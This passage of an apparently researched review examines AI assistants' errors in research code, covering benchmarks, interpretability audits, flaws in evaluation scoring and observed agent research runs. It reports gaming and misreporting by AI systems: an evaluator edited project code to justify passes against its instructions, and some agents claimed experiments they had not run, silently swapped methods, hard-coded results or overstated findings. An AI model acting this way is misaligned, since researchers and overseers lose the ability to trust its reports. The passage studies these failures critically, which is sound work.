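| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | Codex 5.6 Sol | one error per paper | 99% | measured only for an older model |

The age of the models explains much of this result. Both o3 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and recall on CRED more than tripled after the first reasoning models. A current model would very likely find more than 45.7% of the real discrepancies, but none of the studies cited here has tested a current model on them.

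Qwen3-8B is much weaker than GPT-5 but had a higher recall because its task was easier. Samsonau named the mistake to look for in each question, and the planted bugs all came from the same list of 66 patterns. GPT-5 had to compare a whole paper with a whole repository. A hint also helped in the crash tests by Spiess and colleagues, where GPT-5.2 did far better when the prompt mentioned that an error was possible.

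Even recent models do poorly on some kinds of error. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes the economist Alexis Akira Toda, who asked several models to check four published theory papers, each with an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. No model located a true error without substantial human guidance. Four papers is a small sample, and the errors were in mathematical arguments rather than code. But the result appeared in June, only a month before a model reached 99% on CRED, so the age of the models can't fully explain the gap between the two results.

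Detection also depends on what the checker can see. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), a model with a single general prompt reviewed medical manuscripts with 27 planted defects. It found five of six errors in the names of reporting guidelines but only one of five defects in generated code, which a reviewer of the prose mostly can't see. A checker that reads only papers can still be useful. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes that such a checker flagged, mostly minor errors in things like formulas, calculations and tables. But it would be unable to catch the padding fault, because the paper would correctly state that the probe was meant to read the last token.

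A checker that can run the code can also compare its output with the published numbers. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, did this for 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them or their appendices. Checking the flagged articles at an hour each would take one person nearly two years. The comparison won't reveal an error that was in the code from the start, such as leaked test data, because the published number comes from the same faulty code.

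Benchmarks also differ in whether they include error-free cases. If every paper contains an error, a checker's recall doesn't fall when it always reports a problem. A researcher adapting a script doesn't know whether it contains an error, so they need a test that includes error-free code.

*VeriLoop* (2026) reports a test of this kind on 16 folders of AI-run research, seven with defects and nine without. Codex, with read-only access to the files, caught all seven defects and passed all nine clean folders, while a set of fixed rules caught five of the seven. This is encouraging, but seven defects is a small sample. A checker that misses one defect in three on average would still catch all seven about 6% of the time.

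### Bugs that models reproduce from training data

An assistant that adapts code can also add errors that it learned from other people's code. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model See, Model Do?* with 16,899 one-line bugs from Java projects, each paired with the line that later fixed it. They chose small open models trained on The Stack v2, a huge public collection of code, so they could check whether it contained the buggy line, the fixed line, both or neither. Such checks matter because The Stack v2 includes more than 85% of the projects behind six common bug-fixing benchmarks, as Wu and colleagues found.

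For 67% of the pairs of buggy and fixed lines, neither line was in the training data. When only one line was included, it was the fix about twice as often as the bug. Al-Kaswan and colleagues then gave each model the code that came before the line and had it generate five continuations. The models reproduced the buggy line much more often than the fix, especially when the training data included only the bug, and having only the fix in the training data helped little.

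Copying can't be the whole cause, because the models also favoured the bug when neither line was in their training data. The dataset contains only places where a programmer made a mistake, and models trained on programmers' code may be prone to the same mistakes. The bug had also survived longer where the training data included only the buggy line, lasting through an average of 14,152 later changes to the project, compared with 9,328 where it included both lines and 4,735 where it included neither. Long-lived bugs may look especially natural, which would make a model more likely to write them whether or not they were in its training data.

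There is also weak evidence that the models had information about the right answer that they didn't use. Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to the pieces of the buggy and fixed lines. The fix's least probable piece was more probable than the bug's least probable piece in 77% to 79% of pairs, even when the models had seen only the bug. The evidence is weak because other ways of combining the same probabilities favoured the bug. The result still fits the earlier finding that a model can recognise an error it wouldn't have avoided or found unprompted.

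When a bug involved a wrong number, whether a model preferred the bug or the fix depended heavily on which it had seen. By one measure, Mellum-4B preferred the fix in 87 of 118 such pairs when it had seen only the fix, but in only 56 of 158 when it had seen only the bug. In analysis code, the number could be an index, a threshold or a layer number. However, all the models had 15 billion parameters or fewer, and they were completing text rather than editing and running a project. Frontier models may copy bugs much less often.

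*From Discussion to Execution* (Ayon, Wardat and Ahmed, July 2026) describes a tool that uses a model to turn a question on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, into two working data-science programs, one with the bug and one with the fix. With Qwen 2.5-Coder, it succeeded for 58% of the buggy programs and 52% of the fixed ones. This gap doesn't show that models are more likely to write buggy code than correct code, because the tool reproduces the bugs on purpose and the question often includes the faulty code.

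Ayon and colleagues had a second model judge whether each program did what it was supposed to do, then compared its verdicts with those of human experts. Gemma 3, the best reviewer overall, had F1 scores of 0.90 to 0.98 on written descriptions of the task, 0.77 on the buggy programs, and 0.54 on the fixed ones, even though it was given the fixed programs' output. A model that reviews a description of an adaptation well may therefore be much worse at reviewing the code.

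### Whether a model can find its own errors

A researcher can easily ask an assistant to check the code it has just adapted, but none of the studies cited here tests whether a model finds unintentional errors in its own adaptations as well as it finds similar errors by someone else.

Some results come close to testing whether a model detects errors in its own work as well as in another's. GPT-5 found 71.3% of the synthetic discrepancies, which it had created itself, but it had planted them deliberately in correct code. An honest error happens when the model doesn't realise the code is wrong. The checks of APE papers show that AI can find errors in AI-written work, but they don't compare a model's own work with another's.

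The closest evidence comes from OpenAI, which tested a code reviewer on known bugs in human-written code and in code written by Codex. As the reviewer was given less time to think, its performance fell faster on the Codex code. Bugs in model-written code may therefore take more effort to find, at least for a reviewer from the same company. The test included only bugs that people had already noticed, so it doesn't cover errors that both the reviewer and the humans missed.

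Self-review may work when the assistant knew the relevant fact but didn't use it while editing, since a direct request to check the indexing could prompt it to use that fact. Self-review is less likely to work if the assistant wrongly believes the new tokenizer pads on the left, because it will then approve the -1 for the same reason it kept it.

How many reviews to run depends partly on whether reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If two reviewers each miss one error in six and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one error in 36. If they share a blind spot, the second review may add nothing, and one in six errors will still get through. Reviews by the same model probably fall between these cases. A different model probably shares fewer blind spots with the author, although models trained on much of the same public code may share some.

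To test whether models are worse at detecting their own errors, researchers could have several models adapt the same pipelines, use a private reference solution to identify the faulty versions, and then have every model review all of them without knowing which model wrote each one. Low recall on a model's own errors might only reflect difficult code, because those are errors it found hard to avoid. Comparing its recall with that of the other models on the same faulty versions would help to separate the two explanations.

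## Audits of AI-run interpretability and evaluation pipelines

The errors in a finished research project, unlike planted ones, have no known location, so finding them takes an audit, in which somebody reads the report, runs the code and compares the two. Researchers have audited AI-run interpretability projects and documented faults in evaluation code, which scores model outputs. A fault in a widely used scoring script can distort the results of every model scored with it, while one in interpretability code gives a wrong account of a single model.

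### How researchers trace a task through a model

Interpretability researchers often study a small task in which a language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In 2022, researchers described how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, does this. The model relies mainly on attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. Components that carry out a task together are called a circuit.

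The logit lens shows what the model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. It takes that layer's activations and applies the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities. If "Mary" has a probability of 5% at one layer and 70% three layers later, the layers in between probably determined the answer.

Activation patching tests whether a component affects the answer. The researcher runs the model on the original sentence and on a changed one in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer is "John". The researcher then repeats the first run but replaces one head's output with its output from the second run. If the probability of "Mary" falls from 70% to 40%, that head was helping the model choose "Mary". If the probability doesn't change, the head may not affect the answer, or its output may be the same for both sentences.

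Patching code, like the probe script in the padding example, depends on token positions. If the tokenizer splits a name in the changed sentence into two tokens, every later token shifts by one position. A script with fixed positions will then copy activations from the wrong word but still print a change in probability.

### An audit of 30 interpretability projects

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI evaluator called MechEvalAgent on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It performs execution-grounded evaluation, which means judging research by running its code and data as well as reading its report. They tried it on 30 projects in three groups of ten:

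- replications by research agents of published findings, such as the indirect-object circuit
- research agents' answers to open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm
- repositories that human researchers had published with their papers.

The evaluator worked through a checklist of yes-or-no items. Some covered coherence, such as whether the conclusions matched the recorded results and whether the code carried out every step of the plan. Others covered reproducibility, including whether each block of code ran and computed what the project described. A fresh session then tried to repeat the experiment from the plan and code, without seeing the report, so that it couldn't copy the numbers. Its results had to come within 5% of the originals. The last few items covered whether the finding held for at least one example on a new model or new data. MechEvalAgent assessed each project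 three times, and an item passed only if it passed every time.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. These figures sound worse than they are, because failing an item in a single run was enough for a project to be counted. The most common coherence failure was a missing measure of statistical uncertainty, which affected all 20 agent-run projects and four of the ten human ones. Over the whole checklist, the agents did almost as well as the humans. The agents' replications passed 75.0% of the items, their open-ended projects 75.7%, and the human-written repositories 78.9%.

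Human experts completed the same checklist in an average of 2.2 hours per project. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour on the agent-run projects and about an hour on the human ones. Its verdicts matched the experts' on 86.4% of the items for the replications and 80.5% for each of the other groups. The counts of issues are more informative than these agreement rates, because most items passed and an evaluator that passed everything would probably have agreed with the experts at least three-quarters of the time.

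| | Experts found it | Experts missed it |
|---|---|---|
| MechEvalAgent found it | 67 | 51 |
| MechEvalAgent missed it | 20 | unknown |

MechEvalAgent caught 77% of the issues that the experts found (67 of 87) and flagged 51 that they did not. If all 51 are real, there were at least 138 issues, of which the evaluator found 86% and the experts 63%. If none are, 43% of the evaluator's flags were false alarms. The experts rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that most of the 51 are real, but all three experts co-wrote the paper and were rating their own tool. Some of the 51 may also have appeared in only one of the three runs. When Bai and colleagues counted an item as failed only if it failed in at least two runs, agreement with the experts rose to 89.4%.

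We can roughly estimate how many issues both the experts and the evaluator missed. If they had found issues independently, the number would be about 20 × 51 / 67, or 15. The true number is probably higher, because they used the same checklist and some faults are hard for anyone to see.

Only one expert judged each project, so the study can't show how often two experts would have agreed. Without that figure, we don't know whether 80% agreement is as good as a second human reviewer would achieve or noticeably worse.

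Bai and colleagues also tested two weaker evaluators, one that read only the final report and one that could see the code but not run it. Average agreement with the experts fell to about 45%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Both evaluators marked too many items as failed, apparently because they couldn't confirm that things worked. The drop is good evidence that an evaluator needs to run the code to give balanced verdicts. The 45% measures agreement with the experts, not the share of faults that can be found by reading code. In Baumgärtner and Gurevych's tests, GPT-5 found many discrepancies between papers and code without running anything.

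### What running the code exposed

In one replication, a research agent studied how GPT-2 Small completes three-letter acronyms. It reported a correlation score of 0.66 for its circuit. MechEvalAgent repeated the experiment and got 0.72, with a similar gap in all three runs. The difference came from one line in the agent's code:

```python
for ex in examples[:20]:
```

The `[:20]` keeps only the first 20 examples. The instructions called for the whole dataset, and the agent didn't mention the limit. Programmers often add a limit like this to speed up a trial run and then forget to remove it, which may have happened here. The human expert reported no problem. The line is easy to overlook because it is valid code and produces a believable score. Like the padding fault, it made the result look worse than it was.

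A second replication concerned the indirect-object task. The agent measured how much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" remained when only the circuit the agent had proposed was active. A circuit that fully accounted for the preference would score about 100%. This one scored -4.2%, so it slightly favored the wrong name. The agent nevertheless concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis.

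Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. That seems likely, since nothing in its own results supported it. Researchers had already found a working circuit for this task, so a score of -4.2% should have made the agent suspect its code or its choice of heads. The agent may have calculated the percentage correctly, but it failed to recognise what the number meant. A test that asked the agent only to predict the code's output would not have detected this failure.

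Other agent-run projects had similar problems. In one, the agent called a circuit important even though switching it off had only 0.73 times the effect of switching off random components. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same evaluator, describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies (experiments that switch components off) when their code showed they hadn't. The human-written repositories also had faults. One lacked the code for two sets of published experiments, and another included a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing curly brace.

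MechEvalAgent and the experts sometimes noticed different things about the same project. An expert criticised one agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium, a larger model, without justification. MechEvalAgent found that the code switched models only if the first one failed to load. This explains the switch but doesn't fully justify it, because the Fred Hutch guide warns against this kind of silent fallback. In another project, an expert noticed that a neuron's reported effect of +0.13 came from a translation task alone, though the agent had presented it as an average over all the tasks. MechEvalAgent missed this. The number was real, so finding the error required checking what it measured against the agent's description.

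### Bugs taken for discoveries

The "strongly supports" verdict fits a pattern that Goodfire had noticed in its own agents, which it describes as biased towards optimism. This bias includes the "eureka"-ing mentioned earlier, in which an agent mistakes a bug for a breakthrough. For example, an agent might be impressed by a probe's 100% accuracy when the script had accidentally included the correct label in each prompt. An experienced researcher would check for such a leak first. Goodfire attributes the difference to intuition that researchers build up over years and that nobody has written down as rules.

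Goodfire has a critic agent review the output after an experiment and list errors and weaknesses in the method. Another critic watches the run live and can interrupt when the research agent seems to be taking a shortcut. The researcher can also discuss an ongoing run with a critic that uses a different company's model. GPT-5 spotted the error in Claude Sonnet 4's code this way. Goodfire's agents also work in notebooks, which keep code, results and comments in one file and make it easier to see which code produced a figure. Bai and colleagues used Goodfire's notebook tool for both their research agents and their evaluator.

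These remedies are sensible, but Goodfire gives no figures for how many errors they catch. MechEvalAgent's results suggest that a critic will be much more useful if it can rerun the experiment. Goodfire also recommends giving several agents the same open-ended question and treating agreement as a form of replication. That works best if the agents write their code separately, because agents that all start from the same faulty loading script may reach the same wrong answer.

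Letting an AI evaluator run code also gives it the chance to change that code. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. It also altered code that it was supposed to copy exactly, or ran selected functions instead of the whole. When the evaluator repairs code in this way, its pass applies to the repaired version, and the original remains faulty. Bai and colleagues largely solved the problem by restricting the evaluator's access to files, tracking changes with version control and tightening the instructions. They also found that the evaluator was reluctant to report failures and tended to interpret ambiguous checklist items in whichever way let the project pass.

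### Why matching a published answer proves little

Replications are convenient for testing agents because the answer is already published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, examined how much a match with that answer proves. They built a research agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits from earlier papers, each with 8 to 64 components. Two were for the indirect-object task, each in a different model, and the other four were for comparing years, completing acronyms, naming an object's colour, and tracking which object is in which box.

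The agent had to explain what each component does. It proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments such as patching, read the results and revised its ideas, making about 14 tool calls per component. It used ready-made functions for the experiments, so the study tests how well an agent interprets results, not whether it can write the code. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the roles listed in the original paper.

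The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, though seldom perfectly. A simpler system, which explained a fixed set of experimental results in one pass and could not test anything, did about as well. Counting matches therefore did not measure the agent's main strength, designing new prompts that could prove its hypotheses wrong. Some explanations were also easy to match by chance. The paper on comparing years lists only two roles, so a random choice between them would be right half the time.

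A model can also get a match by recalling the answer from memory. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the indirect-object circuit, with no experiments or web access. It named all three of the main name mover heads by layer and number, along with most of the rest of the circuit. In its working notes, it got the task backwards and wrote that the repeated name is the right answer, but it corrected this in its final answer. So a model can recite the parts of a circuit while confused about what the circuit does. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

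The agent's reports gave little sign of this. During the analysis Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the paper's. They also contained mistakes, which a reader might have taken as evidence that the agent was working things out for itself. On the box-tracking task, Claude said it didn't know the published circuit but still guessed a mechanism much like the real one. Researchers have studied only a few circuits in detail, and the same kinds of head appear in several of them, so a guess informed by the literature has a good chance of being right.

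To separate memory from reasoning, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the evidence. They shuffled the results of each experiment at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

result shown = (1 - *a*) × original + *a* × shuffled

The agent sees the real results when *a* is 0 and only shuffled ones when *a* is 1. An agent that relied on memory alone would do equally well at every value of *a*. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, the accuracy of both the agent and the simpler system changed little up to *a* = 0.7 and fell sharply above it.

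The sharp fall shows that memory can't explain the whole performance, because the systems did badly once the evidence was nearly all noise. Where performance stayed flat, Claude may have used its memory of the circuit to fill in what the noise had hidden, or it may have recovered the pattern from the damaged results.

A made-up example shows how the second could happen. Suppose the logit lens's true output gives "Mary" a probability of 0.80, and shuffling moves that 0.80 to an unrelated word, "carpet", leaving almost nothing for "Mary". At *a* = 0.6, the agent sees 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32 for "Mary" and 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48 for "carpet". On the next prompt, the unrelated word will be different, but the correct name will again have about 0.32. After ten prompts, the pattern is fairly obvious. At *a* = 0.9, the correct name has only 0.08 and is much easier to miss.

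Both explanations may be partly true, and this test can't distinguish between them. A better test might swap the labels of two heads, so that experiments on "head 9.9" actually run on a head with a different role. An agent that still called it a name mover would be reciting the paper. As in the tests where "+" means subtraction, the familiar answer would be wrong.

The published answer may be wrong or incomplete. An earlier paper on the indirect-object task in Pythia-160M, another small model, describes head 2.6 as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. In the box-tracking task, the original paper says one large group of heads fetches the correct object. Over 500 examples, one of these heads attended most to the correct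 object 90% of the time, and another 2% of the time. An agent that described the second head accurately would have lost marks for disagreeing with the paper.

Haklay and colleagues propose an alternative measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's output, so the researchers exchanged the weights of every pair of heads to check whether the heads the agent had grouped together were interchangeable. On a scale from -1 to 1, random groupings scored between -0.28 and -0.18 on average, the experts' groupings between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's between -0.13 and 0.07. An agent can't do well just by sounding like the paper, although a remembered grouping would still score well. The measure also doesn't assess explanations, so an agent could group the heads correctly and describe their role wrongly.

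### Faults in the code that scores models

An evaluation pipeline builds a prompt, collects the model's reply, extracts the answer, compares it with the correct one and combines the results into a score. In 2025 and 2026, researchers documented faults at each of these steps.

An evaluation's prompt can change without anyone editing it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes a case in EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for scoring models. Turning on the setting that formats prompts as a chat also moved each worked example out of the user's message and into its own turn of the conversation, which nobody had requested. Prompt format can greatly affect scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found differences of up to 40 points between prompting modes on one cybersecurity task.

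Extraction can matter even more. Models rarely reply with only the answer, so the pipeline has to find it in the text, usually by searching for a pattern. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this step alone by scoring one saved set of replies to 1,319 school maths problems with three extraction rules. The table shows the lowest and highest scores, along with cases from the other two papers. In every row, both scores come from the same replies.

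| Model | Lower score | Higher score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, school maths | 54.59% | 90.37% | Searching for answer phrases and equals signs, or taking the last number |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, school maths | 23.2% | 56.6% | Rejecting or accepting a dollar sign before the number |
| Primus-Merged, cybersecurity | 0.3% | 80.0% | Requiring an exact match, or only a matching beginning |

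In the second row, the strict rule required the answer in the form "#### 18", but the model wrote "#### $18". The rule rejected 617 of 1,000 replies, 336 of which were correct. A researcher who saw only the 23.2% score would have concluded that the model was bad at arithmetic.

When two scoring rules give different results, the higher score isn't always the right one. A rule that takes the last number would extract 20 from "18, not 20", and a rule that checks only the beginning might mark "B or C" correct when the answer is B. Somebody has to read a sample of the replies to find out which rule scores them more accurately.

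Some pipelines exclude replies they can't parse from the score. If a pipeline can parse 40 of 100 replies and 30 of those are correct, excluding the rest gives a score of 75%, while counting them as wrong gives 30%. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* found this fault in a task on rating the severity of software vulnerabilities, where it affected nine of ten models. Giving the unparsed replies the worst possible mark lowered the nine models' scores by a median of 55.9 points.

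Before August 2025, EleutherAI's evaluation harness could mark correct answers to some maths problems wrong, because it removed the formatting around the reference answer before passing it to a checker that needed the formatting. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) confirmed the fault by scoring the benchmark's own reference solutions, which got about 70% when they should have got close to 100%. Studies that used the affected versions may have underestimated their models.

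In other pipelines, the comparison never happened. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, reports four faults in the study's own code for scoring programs. One concerned HumanEval, a set of programming problems that each come with a function called `check`. Applied to the quiz-scoring function from earlier, the mistake looks like this:

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(["a"], ["b"]) == 0

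# missing: check(score)
```

The first two lines define a test, and the last line runs it. Without the last line, any program that loads without an error passes, including one that always returns 1. A second set of tests also never ran. Six analysis scripts counted a program as fully correct if it passed more than half of its tests. A program could also pass by returning an object built to count as equal to anything. All four faults could only raise scores.

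The errors in the scoring code also affected training, because Fetanat had used the same code to reward some of the models as they learned. A program that failed its tests could receive as much reward as one that passed. Fetanat dropped the models trained this way from the analysis and withheld the affected scores for the others. Fetanat also left the corrected scores unpublished, because the scoring code had changed again since they were calculated.

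An evaluation pipeline can produce a correct verdict and still record the wrong one. *Position* (2026) describes a 3,700-line system for comparing research agents, with one part written in Python and another in Go. One part determined whether each script had succeeded, but a default value in the other hid that verdict, so the system recorded every failed script as a success. Tests of the separate parts, tests of the whole system and inspection of the output all missed the fault. The developers found it only by going through the database.

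The closest parallel to pattern-matching is a fault in *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which compares ways of getting better answers from a model. In majority voting, the model produces several answers and the most common one is used. In Best-of-N, the model also produces several answers but then chooses one itself. The analysis code took a majority vote whenever a record contained a list of answers. Best-of-N records also contain such a list, so the code ignored the model's choice and scored majority voting instead. Given the answers 18, 18, 18, 20 and 24, with 20 as the model's choice, the code would have scored 18.

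The results did not look odd, and the researchers noticed the fault only when they calculated the accuracy of the model's choices for another purpose. The Best-of-N scores in their main table matched the majority-vote scores to the decimal place in all four settings, while the true scores were 8 to 17 points lower. The fault had made Best-of-N seem about as good as the baseline. Such discoveries may be fairly common in careful projects. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) list six failures of their own measurements, each of which had already convinced them of something false.

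Even when every answer has the right mark, the final statistics can be wrong. METR (2026), an organisation that measures how well AI handles long tasks, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Length here means the time a person would need. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success depends on the task's length *t*, the horizon *h* and a slope *β*:

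chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(-*β*(log *h* - log *t*)))

Until March 2026, the calculation included an unintended penalty on steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too flat. For a model that completes 88% of one-hour tasks, the curve reaches 50% at about 7.3 hours with a slope of 1, but at just over 9 hours with a slope of 0.9. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This is small compared with METR's other uncertainty, since the choice of tasks alone can often shift a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

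### Who wrote and who found these faults

In most of these cases it is unclear whether AI wrote the faulty code, so they are weak evidence about whether an assistant makes more scoring errors than a person. They do show that an assistant may inherit faults when it adapts an existing pipeline. For example, an assistant that carefully preserved the old maths checker's behaviour would have kept its fault too.

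People both built and corrected the scoring for CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini found several grading errors in December 2025. The benchmark's makers had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within the range they expected from those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range contained only that number, so the grader rejected correct answers over tiny rounding differences. Other tasks had more than one valid interpretation. After the makers regraded eight tasks and removed one that nobody could reproduce any longer, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 78% to 95%.

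The errors mattered less when the best agents scored about 20%, because few of them got far enough to give a correct answer that the grader would reject. As agents improve, a larger share of their remaining failures may come from grading errors. But checking only the failures can raise a score, not lower it, because it would miss a fault like Fetanat's, which lets wrong answers pass.

AI systems have also begun to find such faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a tool in which language models compare a benchmark's instructions, reference solutions and scoring code. The tool found 12 problems in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors confirmed, some of which made tasks impossible. On 50 tasks from a biology benchmark, it identified 83.3% of the issues experts had found, as well as defects human reviewers had missed. Auditing 50 complex tasks cost less than $15.

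A larger audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), covered 168 benchmarks. The AI auditor found serious problems in more than a quarter of the tasks, including wrong reference answers and software conflicts. Removing these tasks changed the ranking of models and raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Expert reviewers and independent bug reports supported the auditor's findings. The higher averages don't prove that the models had been underrated by that much, because mistakenly removing difficult but fair tasks would also raise the averages.

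## What agents did in observed research runs

Researchers have also followed agents through whole projects, saving the code, the logs and sometimes the agents' working notes. They planted no faults, so the agents made the errors on their own, often after a download failed or the computing time ran out. The drawback is that nobody knew the right result in advance.

### Runs that finished without carrying out the method

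Yu, Xu and colleagues (*Beyond Execution*, 2026) built ABE-Ralph, a system in which a Claude agent tries to reproduce a published machine-learning method and a set of checks compares the attempt with the original paper. Across 30 methods, they reported that 93% of the runs executed robustly, but only 13 of the 30 (43%) were clean. The other 17 departed from the original study in at least one way that a successful exit wouldn't reveal.

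Each run starts from a constraint file, which lists what the agent must keep fixed. The file for DPR, a system that finds text passages to answer questions, names two datasets, the older keyword search that DPR has to beat, and the expected scores. For example, the right passage should be among the first 20 results for about 78% of questions, with 73% to 80% acceptable. The file also limits the agent to 18 hours on a laptop graphics card. An agent that runs out of memory may process fewer examples at a time, but it may not shrink the input data. GPT-4.1 generated this file, so nothing would enforce a requirement that it left out.

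ABE-Ralph then applies three checks:

- The numerical check compares the results with the paper's. The new method has to beat the baseline if it did so originally, and its score has to be close to the published one.
- The semantic check has Claude read the agent's report alongside the paper's main claims and judge whether the run met all of them, some of them or none.
- The structural check searches the program for components that the constraint file lists as essential, so that an agent can't quietly replace part of a neural network with an empty placeholder.

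The paper's formulas describe stricter checks than its step-by-step algorithms do. In the algorithm for the numerical check, ABE-Ralph only confirms that the results file contains the expected dataset and method names. In the structural algorithm, it confirms that a component exists, but not that the component receives the right input. The padding fault would pass both checks because the probe is present and its score has the right label.

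Yu and colleagues sorted the departures into five types. A run could have several, so the counts add up to 33.

| Type of departure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete execution | 16 | Ran one of three required configurations of an image generator and skipped the baseline |
| Unannounced change to the protocol | 6 | Trained a text summariser from scratch after its pretrained weights failed to download |
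| Core method missing or replaced | 5 | Tested the language model BERT on tasks other than those the paper specified |
| Conclusion reversed at small scale | 4 | Found that older image networks beat the Vision Transformer, the opposite of the paper's result |
| Results under the wrong label | 2 | Wrote "acc" where the checker expected "accuracy" |

In the run-by-run list, 12 of the 17 flawed runs had the more serious flaws: a replaced method, a changed protocol or a reversed conclusion. The other five were incomplete, and one of them also had mislabelled results. A reversed conclusion may not be the agent's fault. With little training data, a shallower version of the image network U-Net did better than the full one, which could well be true at that scale. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the original paper was wrong.

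Yu and colleagues give two different accounts of what went wrong in a run on retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which a language model answers questions using documents that a search step has found. According to the main text, the text generator failed to compile, so the agent replaced it with a lookup of exactly matching strings and reached the expected scores without any training. According to the appendix, the search step broke, so the generator answered from memory and got 1.8% of the questions right instead of 42.1%. A reader who saw only the score would notice the second fault but not the first. The paper doesn't make clear which one happened. It also describes the DPR run inconsistently, using it as an example of mislabelled results but listing it as clean.

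These discrepancies matter because the same system produced the runs and classified them. ABE-Ralph assigns the types partly by searching for phrases such as "from scratch", "substituted" and "time budget". It could therefore flag a "silent" change when an agent openly reported training from scratch, and might miss the change if the agent hid it. Without people independently reading the same runs, we don't know how many of the 17 flawed and 13 clean classifications would change.

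Yu and colleagues also removed each check in turn. The finished work scored 44.2 on average with all three checks. The average fell by 5.5 points without the semantic check, 1.6 without the structural one and 0.7 without the numerical one, and results varied far more without the semantic check. They removed the semantic check by deleting the instructions that told the agent to audit its work in depth and look for root causes, so the experiment is decent evidence that such instructions improve an agent's work, but much weaker evidence about how many faults the check would catch in somebody else's code.

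### Papers that don't match their own code

Yu and colleagues blame many of the departures on limited computing power, but that can't be the whole explanation, because agents with far more of it also cut corners. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists, mostly current or former staff of US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished extensions of their own papers. Nine agents built on leading models of 2026 received each paper with its code and data, and had to run the new experiments and write a follow-up paper. They had internet access, powerful hardware and no time limit. Their instructions stated every condition they had to meet, including that each number in the paper must trace to a log entry.

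An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, found integrity defects in 114 of the 135 papers, and no paper met all the scientists' conditions. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's own 15 papers passed the integrity check, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the other six agents' papers passed. A single failed item failed a paper, but this strict rule explains little of the failure rate, since only 31 papers passed at least 90% of the items.

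"Integrity defect" covers a good deal more than faulty code. Lee and colleagues sorted the defects into seven overlapping groups.

| Defect | Papers | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code don't match | 90 | Code or text |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 | Usually the text |
| False claims of completed work | 68 | Text |
| Held-out data used during development | 23 | Code or procedure |
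| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | Text |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 | Text |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | Code |

The last column is a rough reading of the categories. Only the hard-coded results and the misuse of held-out data point fairly clearly to the code or the way the agent used it, and together they affected at most 25 papers. The largest group may or may not point to either. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) went through the judge's notes on the same papers and found one that claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, though the code may have been fine in that case. Another paper described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied, so part of the method was missing from the code.

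The code in the other papers may still have been wrong. The judge mainly compared each paper with its code and logs, so a paper that accurately described a bad method would pass those comparisons. The judge might also have missed subtle indexing errors.

The verdicts also depend on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and rubric. It passed 12 on integrity, compared with GPT-6 Astra's six, and the two judges disagreed on eight. The count of 114 of 135 would therefore have been lower with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Both judges found the papers by OpenAI's agents the cleanest, so GPT-6 Astra's good marks for its own work probably aren't favouritism.

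Lee and colleagues read 64 of the run records by hand to find out how the agents went wrong. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four types of formula at two settings, 6 and 7, but the script that launched the experiments included them only at setting 7. The agent then wrote a second script to check that every experiment had finished, but that script took its list of experiments from the launch script. It reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

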